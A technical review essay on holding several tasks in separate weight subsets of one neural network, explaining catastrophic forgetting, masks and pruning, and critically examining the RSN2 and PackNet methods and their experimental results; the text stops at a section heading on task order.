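# Holding Several Unrelated Tasks in Separate Weights of One Neural Network, and the Interference That Remains

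## Tasks, weights and the ways tasks interfere

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights from examples. In the simplest case, a network learns one task, meaning a dataset with its own inputs, outputs and measure of success, such as recognising handwritten digits or predicting house prices. One task rarely needs all the weights, so several tasks can share a network if each gets its own subset. There is then one model to store and run instead of several.

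Researchers keep the subsets apart to limit task interference, meaning any loss on one task that comes from training or running another in the same network. Training on a second task often ruins performance on the first. This happens in large models too. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forgetting in Language Models* that further training can damage a language model's reasoning and even its safety behaviour. Most procedures for separating tasks date from 2017 to 2023, when researchers tried them on small image-recognition networks. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns language models.

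### Weights, masks and pruning

A network consists of layers. A basic layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights k, adds a second list b (the biases) and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function Φ, so its output is Φ(kx + b). The matrix has one entry for every connection between an input and a neuron, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights.

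Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a small batch of examples. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises as each weight rises, and every weight moves a small step in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, or learning rate. Störk (2026) stresses in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* that this update depends only on the current batch. If that batch comes from a new task, nothing in the formula preserves performance on earlier tasks.

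A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one per weight. Multiplying the weights θ by the mask m entry by entry, written θ⊙m, switches off every weight whose mask entry is zero. With weights (0.8, −0.1, 0.5, 0.02) and mask (1, 0, 1, 0), the network runs on (0.8, 0, 0.5, 0). The weights left on form a subnetwork, and a network with every weight on is a dense network. The switched-off weights can stay in storage, so a different mask can turn them on again. One set of weights can therefore serve several tasks if the system stores one mask per task and applies the right one. To choose the mask, the system needs the task identity, which specifies the task the input belongs to. Each mask takes one bit per weight, while the weight itself typically takes 32.

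A mask can multiply the gradient in the same way. A weight whose gradient is multiplied by zero is not updated. So a mask can control which weights the network uses or which weights are trained, and a method may use a different mask for each.

Pruning means choosing weights to switch off, originally to make networks smaller. The pruning rate is the share of weights switched off, so a rate of 80% leaves 20% active. A common method removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Their sudden loss lowers accuracy, but brief retraining usually recovers most of it.

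### Why there should be weights to spare

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposes that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone from the same starting values, can match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. If so, most of the weights are unnecessary for the task the network learned and might be available for another task.

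Frankle and Carbin repeatedly trained a network, pruned its smallest weights and reset the remaining ones to their original starting values before training again. On handwritten digits, a subnetwork with 3.6% of the weights still did as well as the original network. With the original starting values, accuracy fell below the original network's only when 2.9% of the weights remained, but when they kept the mask and drew new random starting values, it did so with about 21% remaining.

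These were small networks trained on small image datasets, and the method worked on the deeper ones only with a gradual increase in learning rate. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) recounts that later researchers found such subnetworks in larger models, including transformers (the design behind language models), by resetting weights to their values at an early training step instead of the very start. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) is more critical, observing that nobody has a practical way to identify the subnetworks before training. This is a serious objection to the hope of reducing the compute needed for training, but it matters less for fitting tasks together, where one can train first and prune afterwards.

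The hypothesis concerns only one task, though, so it does not imply that the leftover weights can learn a different one. A language-model result comes somewhat closer to showing this. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen2.5 models further on mathematics and on sorting names, allowing only a random 1% of the weights to change. They tried 20 random subsets with almost no overlap, and nearly all matched or beat training every weight. But each subset learned the same task in its own copy of the model, and the other 99% of the weights remained active throughout. The experiment therefore shows that the models have plenty of spare room for training, but not that 1% of the weights can perform a task by themselves.

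### Two tasks and one weight

The smallest example has one weight, w. Task A has loss (w − 1)², which is zero at w = 1. Task B has loss (w + 1)², which is zero at w = −1.

Training on A first moves w to 1. Training on B then moves w to −1, which lowers B's loss to 0 but raises A's loss to (−1 − 1)² = 4. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys performance on an earlier one.

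Joint training trains one set of weights on all tasks at the same time, minimising the sum of their losses. In the example, that sum is 2w² + 2, which is lowest at w = 0, where each task has loss 1. A's loss is 1 higher than it would be alone, although nothing was forgotten, since neither task came first. This is called negative transfer. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) defines it by running the same algorithm with and without the other task's data and comparing the losses on the task of interest. The algorithm must be the same because otherwise a difference between methods could be mistaken for harm caused by the data. Comparisons involving masks need the same care, since a subnetwork with 20% of the weights may score below a full-size network merely because it is smaller.

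Both results stem from a shortage of weights. No value of w satisfies both tasks, and the lowest possible total loss is 2. Training on A and then B ends with a total loss of 4, so half of that loss comes from having only one weight and the other half from training in sequence.

With a second weight, the network can compute m₁w₁ + m₂w₂, where the mask (m₁, m₂) is (1, 0) for task A and (0, 1) for task B. Training sets w₁ to 1 and w₂ to −1, which brings both losses to 0. Without the masks, the second weight would not help, because the network would compute w₁ + w₂ for both tasks, which is a single number again.

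Störk gives the general formula. If learning B changes the weights by Δ, A's loss rises by ½ΔᵀΣΔ, where the matrix Σ records how strongly A's data depend on each direction in weight space. In the one-weight example, Σ is 2 and Δ is −2, which gives a rise of 4. The formula is exact when the features stay fixed and only a final linear layer learns. Deeper networks require an averaged version of Σ. Forgetting is zero exactly when Δ has no component along any direction that A depends on. If both tasks depend on the same direction and need different values along it, some loss is unavoidable.

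It takes an experiment to tell whether a real network has forgotten a task or lacks room for it. Marek and colleagues trained a language model with 2 million weights on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition, one after another, and each new task wiped out the earlier ones. The forgetting disappeared when they mixed in examples of the old tasks that the model itself had generated, so the model had had room for all four. But a model with 6 million weights that had already trained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of text could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with the same kind of protection, because it was nearly full.

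There is also a hard limit for tasks with nothing in common. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (Khan, 2026) proves that if T independent tasks each need an amount b of information from a shared internal representation, the representation must carry at least T·b. The bound applies to information, not weights, but it does mean that a representation of fixed capacity can serve only a limited number of such tasks.

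A shortage of weights is harder to tell apart from interference than the one-weight example suggests. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, found that small models fail at rare tasks even when a solution would fit in their weights. Updates for common tasks overwrite what little the model has learned about a rare task before its next examples arrive. A larger model can therefore help by reducing interference as well as by adding room. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) found a similar effect of size when one model was trained on many language pairs. Interference shrank in a model with 176 million weights, and in larger models, training on some languages began to improve translation for others.

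### What "separate" can mean

Researchers use "separate" for arrangements that offer quite different protection against interference. The two-weight network is enough to show the differences. In each row of the table, both weights start at 0, and the network trains first on task A, which changes only w₁, and then on task B.

| Arrangement | A's mask when running | B's mask when running | Weights B may change | Final (w₁, w₂) | Loss on A | Loss on B |
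| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disjoint in the weights trained, all weights running | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | w₂ | (1, −2) | 4 | 0 |
| Disjoint in the weights used at run time | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | w₂ | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Overlapping but protected | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | w₂ | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| Overlapping and unprotected | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | w₁ and w₂ | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |

Tasks are disjoint in the weights trained when no weight receives updates from more than one task. This alone does not prevent interference. Training B does not change w₁, but A runs with w₂ switched on, so training B still changes A's output and A ends up with the full loss of 4. The random subsets of Adewuyi and colleagues are separate in roughly this sense, so putting several of them into one model would not automatically prevent interference between their tasks.

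In the strictest sense, tasks are disjoint when no weight is active at run time for more than one of them. *The Multiple Subnetwork Hypothesis* (Renn, Sotnek and colleagues, 2022) imposes this condition. Training on task B then cannot affect task A, but B also cannot use anything learned for A. Renn and colleagues state that no transfer takes place between the tasks.

In an overlapping but protected arrangement, a later task can use an earlier task's weights without changing them. *Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks* (Kang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) does this by setting the gradient to zero at every weight an earlier task uses. *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) also belongs here, although its tasks train disjoint sets of weights. The third row of the table has the same final weights as the first. Only A's mask differs, and that mask keeps w₂ from affecting A.

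The last row has enough weights for both tasks, but forgetting still occurs because training on B changes w₁ from 1 to 0. Parameter isolation means barring later training from changing a task's weights. *SPARS* (2026) describes isolation methods as having no significant forgetting but limited sharing of knowledge between tasks. When masks overlap, later tasks can draw on earlier ones, but earlier tasks can't benefit from later ones because their weights are frozen.

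### Measuring what survives

The usual measures come from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017). For a sequence of T tasks, R(i, j) is the test accuracy on task j after the network finishes training on task i.

Average accuracy = (1/T) × the sum of R(T, i) over all T tasks

Backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) × the sum of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over all tasks except the last

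Average accuracy measures the finished network's performance. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on old tasks from when the network learned each one to the end of training. If a network scores 95% on its first task and 60% on the same task after learning a second, backward transfer is −0.35. A large negative value indicates catastrophic forgetting, and a positive value means later training improved accuracy on old tasks.

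Kang and colleagues report both measures for five image datasets, including handwritten digits, house numbers and clothing. Five separate networks averaged 93.44%. One network trained on the datasets in turn, with no protection, averaged 80.06%, with backward transfer of −0.17. Joint training gave 91.54%, but they took that figure from earlier work, so small differences from it mean little. Overlapping but protected subnetworks reached between 90.57% and 93.41%, depending on how many weights each task could use, with backward transfer of exactly 0. These results fall in the order expected from the toy example.

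However, a network can have zero backward transfer and still perform poorly. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained on 20 tasks, each consisting of digits rotated by a different angle. Twenty separate networks, each with a twentieth of the hidden neurons, forgot nothing and averaged 67% accuracy, while a single network trained on all the data shuffled together averaged 89%. Part of that gap must come from the tasks being so alike, since the small networks could not learn from one another's examples. The gap would probably be smaller for unrelated tasks. But backward transfer compares a task only with its own earlier score, so it doesn't show whether the task had enough weights to begin with. Comparing the task with a single-task baseline, a separate network of the same design trained only on that task, does show this. The questions for any attempt to hold unrelated tasks in one network are therefore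 whether the tasks fit, how much accuracy they lose against that baseline, and what interference remains once each has its weights.

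## Giving each task its own weights before training

Tasks in disjoint subnetworks cannot disturb one another, but it is uncertain whether a small part of a network, set aside before training, can learn a task about as well as the whole network would. Renn and colleagues proposed that it can. Their Multiple Subnetwork Hypothesis, inspired by the lottery ticket hypothesis, holds that a dense, randomly initialised network contains several disjoint subnetworks, each able to learn its own task, however different the tasks and their inputs are.

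They tested this with a procedure they called Reduction in Sub-Network Neuroplasticity (RSN2). It chooses a task's weights before training on that task, whereas PackNet trains first and prunes afterwards.

### How RSN2 picks the weights

RSN2 handles the tasks one at a time, in five steps:

1. Switch off every weight that an earlier task has taken, and switch on all the others.
2. Run a sample of the new task's training data through the network and compute the gradient of the loss for each active weight.
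3. Keep the weights with the largest gradients, up to the task's share, and switch off the rest.
4. Train only the weights that are still on.
5. Store their values for this task. From then on, the network uses only these weights when it runs the task.

Suppose a layer has five weights and two tasks get 40% each, which is two weights per task. The gradients here are invented.

| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | w₅ |
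| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of gradient for task A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| A's mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Size of gradient for task B | taken | 0.3 | 0.05 | taken | 0.6 |
| B's mask | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Task A takes w₁ and w₄. Task B then takes the best two of the remaining three, and w₃ stays free.

The printed algorithm uses p in two incompatible ways. At the start, p is the percentage of weights that a task receives, since the values for all tasks may add up to at most 100. A later line switches off the p% of weights with the smallest gradients, which would leave the task with (100 − p)%. Five tasks with p = 20 would then each get 80% of the network. The rest of the paper shows that the first meaning is the correct one. Renn and colleagues define p as the largest proportion of weights active for any one task, and they pair a 20% share with a pruning rate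 of 80%. The algorithm should therefore switch off the (100 − p)% of weights with the smallest gradients.

A software library that grew out of the paper fits this reading. In Beyond ML Labs' *Source code for beyondml.tflow.utils.utils*, the user enters the percentage of weights to switch off. The code also ranks weights by the absolute value of the gradient, which the printed algorithm doesn't mention. Without absolute values, RSN2 would first discard the weights with strongly negative gradients, although the loss is as sensitive to them as to weights with equally strong positive gradients. This code is later than the 2022 experiments, which may have run on something slightly different. It also never checks that the tasks' shares fit within a layer. Once earlier tasks have taken a whole layer, every gradient left to compare is zero, so the cutoff is zero and the next task is given all the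 weights those tasks already use.

A large gradient g means that the loss changes quickly when the weight moves. But removing a weight of value w changes the loss by roughly −g·w, so removing a weight with a large gradient may do little harm if the weight is close to zero. RSN2 thus favours weights that training would move a lot, and it chooses them only once, before the network is trained.

### One slice of weights per task

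To store the result, Renn and colleagues add a dimension to each layer. In a layer with m inputs, n neurons and t tasks, the weight matrix k becomes a t × m × n block and the list of biases b a t × n matrix, so that each task has its own slice. For an input x belonging to task i, the layer computes

F(x, i) = Φ(kᵢx + bᵢ)

Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, get the same extra dimension.

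By itself this would be t separate networks in one file, with t times as many weights, as Renn and colleagues acknowledge. What makes it a single network's worth of weights is a further condition. For every position (r, c) in the matrix,

Σᵢ I(kᵢ,ᵣ,꜀) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over the tasks and I is 1 for a nonzero weight and 0 otherwise. At most one task may have an active weight at each position. If a dense network has W weights and each task gets at most a proportion p of them, the total number of active weights is at most t·p·W, with t·p ≤ 1.

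The condition gives each task its own connections but lets tasks share neurons. A task with a 10% share can use all 1,000 neurons in a layer, but only about a tenth of the layer's connections. Two tasks can use the same neuron without interfering because the network applies only one task's connections to each input.

The condition also makes the order of training unimportant in principle. Each weight affects only one task's loss, so the gradient of the summed loss with respect to that weight is the gradient of that task's loss alone. Training two tasks together or one after the other differs only in practical matters, such as when to stop. In three experiments with sequential training, Renn and colleagues recorded the test losses after each stage and saw no deterioration on earlier tasks. The design guarantees this result, so it confirms only that the masks worked as intended. The experiments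 are more informative about how well a network can perform a task with so few weights.

### The eight experiments

Most of the experiments use small images from three datasets, each with ten classes: handwritten digits (MNIST), greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). The others use house prices in Boston, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and race. The fully connected network has six layers of 1,000 neurons. The convolutional network in experiments 1, 2, 4 and 6 has four convolutional layers followed by two layers of 256 neurons, and experiment 8 uses a deeper one.

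| Experiment | Network | Tasks and share of weights | Subnetworks | Single-task baselines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Convolutional | Clothing, five times, 20% each | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90%, 92%; all five combined 92% | 92% |
| 2 | Convolutional | Five easiest clothing classes; five hardest; 20% each | 98%; 84% | 92% on all ten classes |
| 3 | Fully connected | Digits; clothing; 10% each | 97%; 86% | 97%; 88% |
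| 4 | Convolutional | Digits; clothing; 20% each | 99%; 90% | 99%; 92% |
| 5 | Fully connected | Digits; clothing; house prices; 10% each | 97%; 87%; 0.016 | 97%; 88%; 0.017 |
| 6 | Convolutional | CIFAR-10, 20%; digits and clothing, 10% each | 60%; 98%; 89% | 47%; 99%; 92% |
| 7 | Fully connected | Digits; clothing; house prices; film reviews; 10% each | 97%; 87%; 0.011; 82% | 97%; 88%; 0.017; 80% |
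| 8 | Deeper convolutional | Age; gender; race; CIFAR-10; 25% each | 55%; 89%; 77%; 50% | 32%; 48%; 14%; 10% |

Percentages are accuracy on test data. The house-price figures are mean squared errors on prices rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so lower is better. An error of 0.017 corresponds to a typical miss of about 13% of the price range.

The paper is inconsistent in two places. For experiment 3, its appendix gives 98% and 87%, each one point higher than in the main text. For experiment 6, the results table gives CIFAR-10 a 20% share, but the text describes the whole model as pruned to 90%, which would leave 10%.

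### How close the subnetworks come

Renn and colleagues conclude that the multitask networks performed each task almost as well as dedicated networks, and sometimes better. This is fair for digits, where no subnetwork lost more than a point. But digits are an easy test, and the fully connected network has about 5.8 million weights, so even a 10% share gives the digit task about 580,000.

Clothing is harder, and the subnetworks lost 1 to 3 points on it in each of experiments 3 to 7. These losses are larger as a proportion of the error rate than of the accuracy. In experiment 6, accuracy fell from 92% to 89%, so the error rate rose from 8% to 11%, an increase of more than a third. The clothing task had only 10% of the convolutional network in that experiment. In experiment 4, it had 20% and lost 2 points.

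Renn and colleagues trained each baseline only once, so a difference of a point or two may only reflect variation between runs. The house-price results give a rough idea of that variation. Experiments 5 and 7 used the same network, share and order of tasks up to that point, yet the error was 0.016 in one and 0.011 in the other. That difference of 0.005 is nearly as large as the subnetwork's apparent advantage of 0.006 over the baseline in experiment 7. The two-point gain on film reviews also comes from a single run and deserves the same caution. The clothing deficit is more convincing because it recurs across experiments, although experiments 3, 5 and 7 share one baseline run, and experiments 4 and 6 share another.

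The largest gains over the baselines occur where the baselines trained badly. In experiment 6, a fifth of the weights reached 60% on CIFAR-10, while a full network of the same design reached 47%. The full network could have reached at least 60%, because a dense network can match any of its subnetworks by setting the other weights to zero. Its lower score must therefore reflect poor training or an early stop, so the 13-point difference doesn't measure what separate networks can do.

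Experiment 8 is worse in this respect. Its CIFAR-10 baseline scored 10%, which is what guessing achieves with ten equally common classes. The per-class scores in the appendix show that each of the four baselines gave the same output for every input. One labeled every face female, and another labeled every picture a dog. Renn and colleagues acknowledge that these baselines failed to converge, but still count the experiment among those in which the multitask model matched or exceeded its controls. The stopping rule may have contributed. Training ended after five epochs (passes through the data) without improvement, and all four tasks trained together. If the rule used their combined loss, improvement on one task would have kept all four training, while each baseline would have stopped when its own task stopped improving. The experiment shows that the subnetworks learned something, but not how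 much isolation reduces accuracy.

In Experiment 2, the subnetworks choose among five classes and the baseline among ten, so the subnetworks' accuracies of 98% and 84% aren't comparable with the baseline's 92%. The appendix allows a somewhat better comparison through the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's members that the network finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. Averaged over the five hard classes, F1 was about 0.84 for the subnetwork and 0.85 for the baseline. The subnetwork therefore did no better on those classes, even though it had half as many classes to choose from.

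Experiment 1 gives the clearest comparison, since all five subnetworks learn the baseline's task. Four of them lost 2 points of accuracy and one lost none. Combining their predictions gave 92%, the same as training the whole network once, so dividing the network did not improve accuracy in this experiment.

### What the tasks did not keep separate

The multitask networks also contain weights outside the common pool. In experiment 5, the house-price task has an extra layer to bring its inputs to the right shape, because it has 13 input features while an image has 784 pixels. In experiment 6, CIFAR-10 has its own first convolutional layer because its images are in colour. In experiment 7, the film-review task has its own first layer and an embedding that turns each of 10,000 words into two numbers. Renn and colleagues did not prune the embedding's 20,000 weights.

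These additions are small beside 5.8 million weights and probably don't explain the results, but the tasks did need slightly more than one ordinary network. A new kind of input also needs new weights of its own, so the common part of the network shrinks if the tasks are too unrelated.

Experiment 8 departs further from the hypothesis. The three face tasks share one set of convolutional weights and have separate weights only in the later, fully connected layers. The convolutional layers are therefore trained jointly on all three, so the tasks can interfere with or help each other there. CIFAR-10 has its own 25% of the convolutional weights, and half of all the convolutional weights go unused. The good results on faces could be partly due to sharing weights between tasks, which RSN2 is supposed to avoid.

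The method also saves less storage than one might expect. The multitask model in experiment 8 took 130 MB on disk, against 203 MB for the four baselines together, so it was about two and a half times the size of an average baseline. Renn and colleagues had not saved it in a sparse format, which would skip the zeros in each task's slice. They also estimate that an organisation could save 80% of its costs by running one five-task model on one machine instead of five models on five machines. Much of that saving comes from using one machine, which could also run five small separate models.

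### The missing controls

Three checks would have shown what RSN2 itself contributes: choosing the weights at random while keeping the same shares, training a small dense network with as many weights as one subnetwork, and repeating every run with different random seeds.

Experiment 1 gives a reason to doubt that the choice of weights matters. With five shares of 20%, the last subnetwork gets the weights left over from the other four. It scored highest, at 92%, when it should have scored lowest if large gradients identified the best weights. This is again a single run.

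Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, ran the random-mask comparison for similar methods. One of them, SNIP, closely resembles RSN2 because it ranks weights by the size of the gradient multiplied by the weight. They pruned image networks before training, then shuffled each mask at random within its layer. They repeated each experiment three to five times, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The same shuffling reduced accuracy when the mask came from a trained network. The pruning methods used before training had found a good number of weights to remove from each layer, but not which ones.

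This is a problem for RSN2, which removes the same proportion of weights from every layer and so varies only in which weights it removes within each layer. Its masks may do no better than random ones. Frankle and colleagues did not test RSN2, but they tested random pruning at an even rate across layers. On CIFAR-10, the standard network VGG-16 kept its full accuracy until random pruning had removed 20% of its weights. The figure was 59% with SNIP and 93.1% with pruning after training. RSN2 removes 75 to 90% before training, so it will probably lose accuracy on tasks harder than digit recognition.

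Choosing a mask may not even require a sample of the task's data. *Pruning at Initialization* (2023), a later paper than the similarly titled *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, chose masks using completely random inputs, then trained on real images. Randomised masks did about as well as the masks that established methods picked from the same noise, and usually better. The library that followed RSN2 includes a function that computes each task's gradients from random inputs and outputs, so the shape of a task's data is the only thing about the task that affects its mask.

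If random masks do as well, that would weaken the case for RSN2's selection step but support the broader hypothesis, since usable subnetworks would be easy to find. *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse* (Gadhikar, Mukherjee and Burkholz, 2022) reports that randomly pruned networks can often compete with dense ones. It also proves that a randomly pruned network can approximate any target network if it is wider by a factor that grows as 1/log(1/s), where s is the pruning rate. The intuition is that if each connection is removed with probability s, then k interchangeable connections are all removed with probability sᵏ. To keep that probability below a small δ, k must be at least log(1/δ)/log(1/s). The factor 1/log(1/s) is about 4.5 at a pruning rate of 80% and 9.5 at 90%, so halving a task's share of the connections roughly doubles the width this argument requires.

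Adewuyi and colleagues found that training a random 1% of a language model's weights worked better than training the same number of weights in only the first or only the last layer. Performance fell sharply when they trained only 0.01%. A subnetwork would presumably need far more weights if the others were switched off.

Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets depended on their particular starting values. Subnetworks chosen before training do not seem to, since Frankle and colleagues could also give theirs new random starting values without losing accuracy. So for RSN2's subnetworks, "contains" in the Multiple Subnetwork Hypothesis may mean only that a dense network has enough weights to make several sparse networks.

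That makes the small dense network an important comparison. A subnetwork with 10% of the fully connected network's weights has about as many as a dense network with six layers of 270 neurons. If the small network did equally well, an engineer could train ten of them instead of using masks. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020) gives some reason to think it would do worse. Wide image networks with a fixed random mask outperformed narrow dense ones with the same number of weights, and the benefit was largest when the narrow network was very narrow. Subnetworks may therefore have an advantage because they spread a task's weights over many neurons. But this advantage would not require RSN2's gradients, and nobody has shown that it holds for these tasks.

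### What followed

No one appears to have independently replicated the eight experiments. Their direct continuation is a software package, Beyond ML Labs' *BeyondML (formerly MANN)*, which has added layers for transformers and sparse storage for running the finished model. Its release notes contain no new experimental results. According to the notes, pruning each task by its gradients works only with certain kinds of layer, and one training procedure built on this pruning has known bugs in convolutional networks.

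One of the package's newer layers, from Beyond ML Labs, departs from the original selection rule by keeping the largest weights instead of those with the largest gradients. The weights are random before training, so this amounts to a random mask that favours large starting values. Another addition prunes gradually during training, removing a further 1% of the weights each time performance passes a chosen threshold. Renn and colleagues had suggested pruning during training as future work, hoping it would allow smaller subnetworks and better accuracy than a single cut at the start.

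Other researchers also use a subnetwork for each task but choose it differently. *TSN-Affinity* (2026), which concerns systems that learn to act from recorded behaviour, attaches a trainable score to every weight and gives each new task the highest-scoring weights among those available to it, so the choice can improve as the task is learned. Each task receives a fraction of the available weights, not of the whole layer.

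Recent work has also moved away from strict separation. In *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (2026), a new task's subnetwork combines unused weights with weights from earlier tasks, so it can build on what the network learned from a similar task. RSN2 doesn't allow this, even for tasks as similar as two sets of clothing classes. Its equal split of every layer may also suit related tasks poorly. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks jointly on related tasks with a penalty that favours few connections. Task-specific weights emerged mainly in the deeper layers, while the early layers stayed shared.

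## Adding tasks one at a time by pruning and freezing

Unlike RSN2, PackNet chooses a task's weights only after training on the task, and it lets later tasks use them too.

### The training cycle

Mallya and Lazebnik start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They prune it, retrain it and freeze the weights that remain. Every further task then goes through the same cycle:

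1. Add a new output layer and train all the free weights on the task. The frozen weights stay switched on but do not change.
2. In each layer, rank the weights just trained by absolute value and set the smallest to zero, usually 75% of them.
3. Retrain the surviving weights on the same task to recover the lost accuracy.
4. Freeze the survivors permanently.
5. Hand the zeroed weights to the next task.

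Retraining takes about half as many epochs as the first round of training, so adding a task takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning (continuing to train an existing network on new data).

Take a filter with 25 weights. If ImageNet keeps 10, the second task trains the other 15. Suppose the second task keeps 10 of those and frees 5 for the third task to train. At run time, ImageNet uses its own 10 weights, the second task uses 20 and the third uses all 25. Each task keeps a separate set of trained weights, but its subnetwork also includes the weights kept for all earlier tasks. Its mask switches off only the weights trained later.

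### Accuracy against separate networks

The main experiment added three tasks to VGG-16, each with a few thousand training images: classifying 200 species of bird, 196 models of car and 102 kinds of flower. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified. In the first column, only the output layer is new.

| Task | New output layer only | PackNet, ImageNet pruned by 50% | PackNet, ImageNet pruned by 75% | Separate networks |
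| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 28.42 | 29.33 | 30.87 | 28.42 |
| Birds | 36.76 | 25.72 | 24.95 | 22.57 |
| Cars | 56.42 | 18.08 | 15.75 | 13.97 |
| Flowers | 20.50 | 10.09 | 9.75 | 8.65 |
| Storage | 562 MB | 595 MB | 595 MB | 2,173 MB |

When 75% of the ImageNet weights were pruned, errors on the added tasks were within 1.1 to 2.4 points of those of separate networks, and the whole model took 27% of the storage. The PackNet figures average three runs of each of the six orders of the added tasks, so they are much more reliable than the single runs behind RSN2. Pruning 75% of the ImageNet weights instead of 50% raised the error on ImageNet by 1.5 points but lowered the error on cars by 2.3, because it left more weights for the later tasks.

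Mallya and Lazebnik also tried Learning without Forgetting, which leaves every weight trainable and is designed to keep the network's old outputs stable during new training. It did worse on all four tasks, and ImageNet error rose to 39.23%.

VGG-16 is an easy case for PackNet because many of its roughly 140 million weights are redundant. But PackNet also worked on ResNet-50, which has 27 million weights, and DenseNet-121, which has only 8.6 million. These runs pruned 50% of the weights after training on ImageNet.

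| Task | ResNet-50, PackNet | ResNet-50, separate | DenseNet-121, PackNet | DenseNet-121, separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 24.29 | 23.84 | 25.60 | 25.56 |
| Birds | 21.13 | 19.56 | 21.84 | 19.72 |
| Cars | 13.75 | 12.99 | 15.55 | 13.15 |
| Flowers | 7.10 | 8.50 | 7.71 | 8.02 |
| Storage | 112 MB | 389 MB | 36 MB | 119 MB |

PackNet even beat the separate networks on flowers. Mallya and Lazebnik suggest that these full networks overfitted, learning peculiarities of the 2,040 training images that did not carry over to new ones. But the baselines may just have been weak. In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) trained for 30 epochs instead of 20. Their separate ResNet-50 networks had errors of 17.17% on birds, 8.17% on cars and 3.44% on flowers, while PackNet, adding the tasks in that order, had errors of 19.59%, 13.89% and 6.96%. The gap on cars was nearly 6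 points, compared with less than 1 in the original experiment. PackNet probably loses more accuracy on compact networks than the first results suggested.

All these tasks involve classifying photographs, and the features learned on ImageNet are useful for each of them. The tasks are more closely related than predicting house prices and recognising digits, so the results provide little evidence about completely unrelated tasks.

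### A large second task

Places365 is harder to add, with 1.8 million photographs of scenes, more than ImageNet has. The table compares PackNet on VGG-16 with a network that the creators of Places365 had trained jointly on both datasets.

| Method | ImageNet error | Places365 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate networks | 28.42 | 46.35 |
| Joint training | 33.49 | 45.98 |
| PackNet, ImageNet pruned by 50% | 29.33 | 47.44 |
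| PackNet, ImageNet pruned by 75% | 30.87 | 46.99 |

Joint training raised the ImageNet error by 5 points and slightly lowered the Places365 error. Mallya and Lazebnik attribute the ImageNet increase to the difficulty of choosing how much of each dataset to mix in and finding training settings that suit both. PackNet avoids this problem because it trains on each task separately. However, one jointly trained network is not enough to establish that joint training must raise the ImageNet error by 5 points. A different mixture might have shifted some of the added error to Places365.

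Mallya and colleagues first trained PackNet on Places365 for only 10 epochs, compared with 60 to 90 for the other networks. When they trained it for 20 epochs, the error with ImageNet pruned by 50% fell from 47.44% to 46.64%, within 0.3 points of the separate network's error.

### The shrinking supply of free weights

PackNet prunes a fixed percentage of the free weights, so each task keeps fewer weights than the one before. VGG-16 has about 134 million weights, excluding the output layer. The table tracks them, in millions, when 50% are pruned after training on ImageNet and 75% of the free weights are pruned after each added task.

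| Task | Free before the task | Kept by the task | Free afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 134 | 67 | 67 |
| First added | 67 | 16.75 | 50.25 |
| Second added | 50.25 | 12.6 | 37.7 |
| Third added | 37.7 | 9.4 | 28.3 |
| Tenth added | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

The k-th added task keeps 67 × 0.25 × 0.75ᵏ⁻¹ million weights. The free weights never quite run out, but the tenth added task keeps less than a tenth as many as the first added task. It still runs on a large network because it also uses the roughly 129 million weights frozen for earlier tasks.

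A higher pruning rate leaves more weights for late tasks. At 90%, the first added task would keep 6.7 million weights and the tenth would keep 2.6 million, twice as many as the tenth would keep at 75%. The first added task may lose little accuracy. When Mallya and Lazebnik added single tasks to the half-pruned VGG-16, pruning 90% of the free weights and retraining raised the error from 15.75% to 17.84% on cars, from 24.13% to 24.72% on birds and from 8.96% to 9.48% on flowers. So few weights are enough because the new tasks rely heavily on the frozen ImageNet weights.

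Another solution is to let each of N tasks keep 1/N of the weights. *PackNet* does not do this, but *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version that does. With ten added tasks, each would get 6.7 million of the 67 million free weights. This requires knowing N at the start, which is often impossible when new tasks keep arriving.

### Why the order matters

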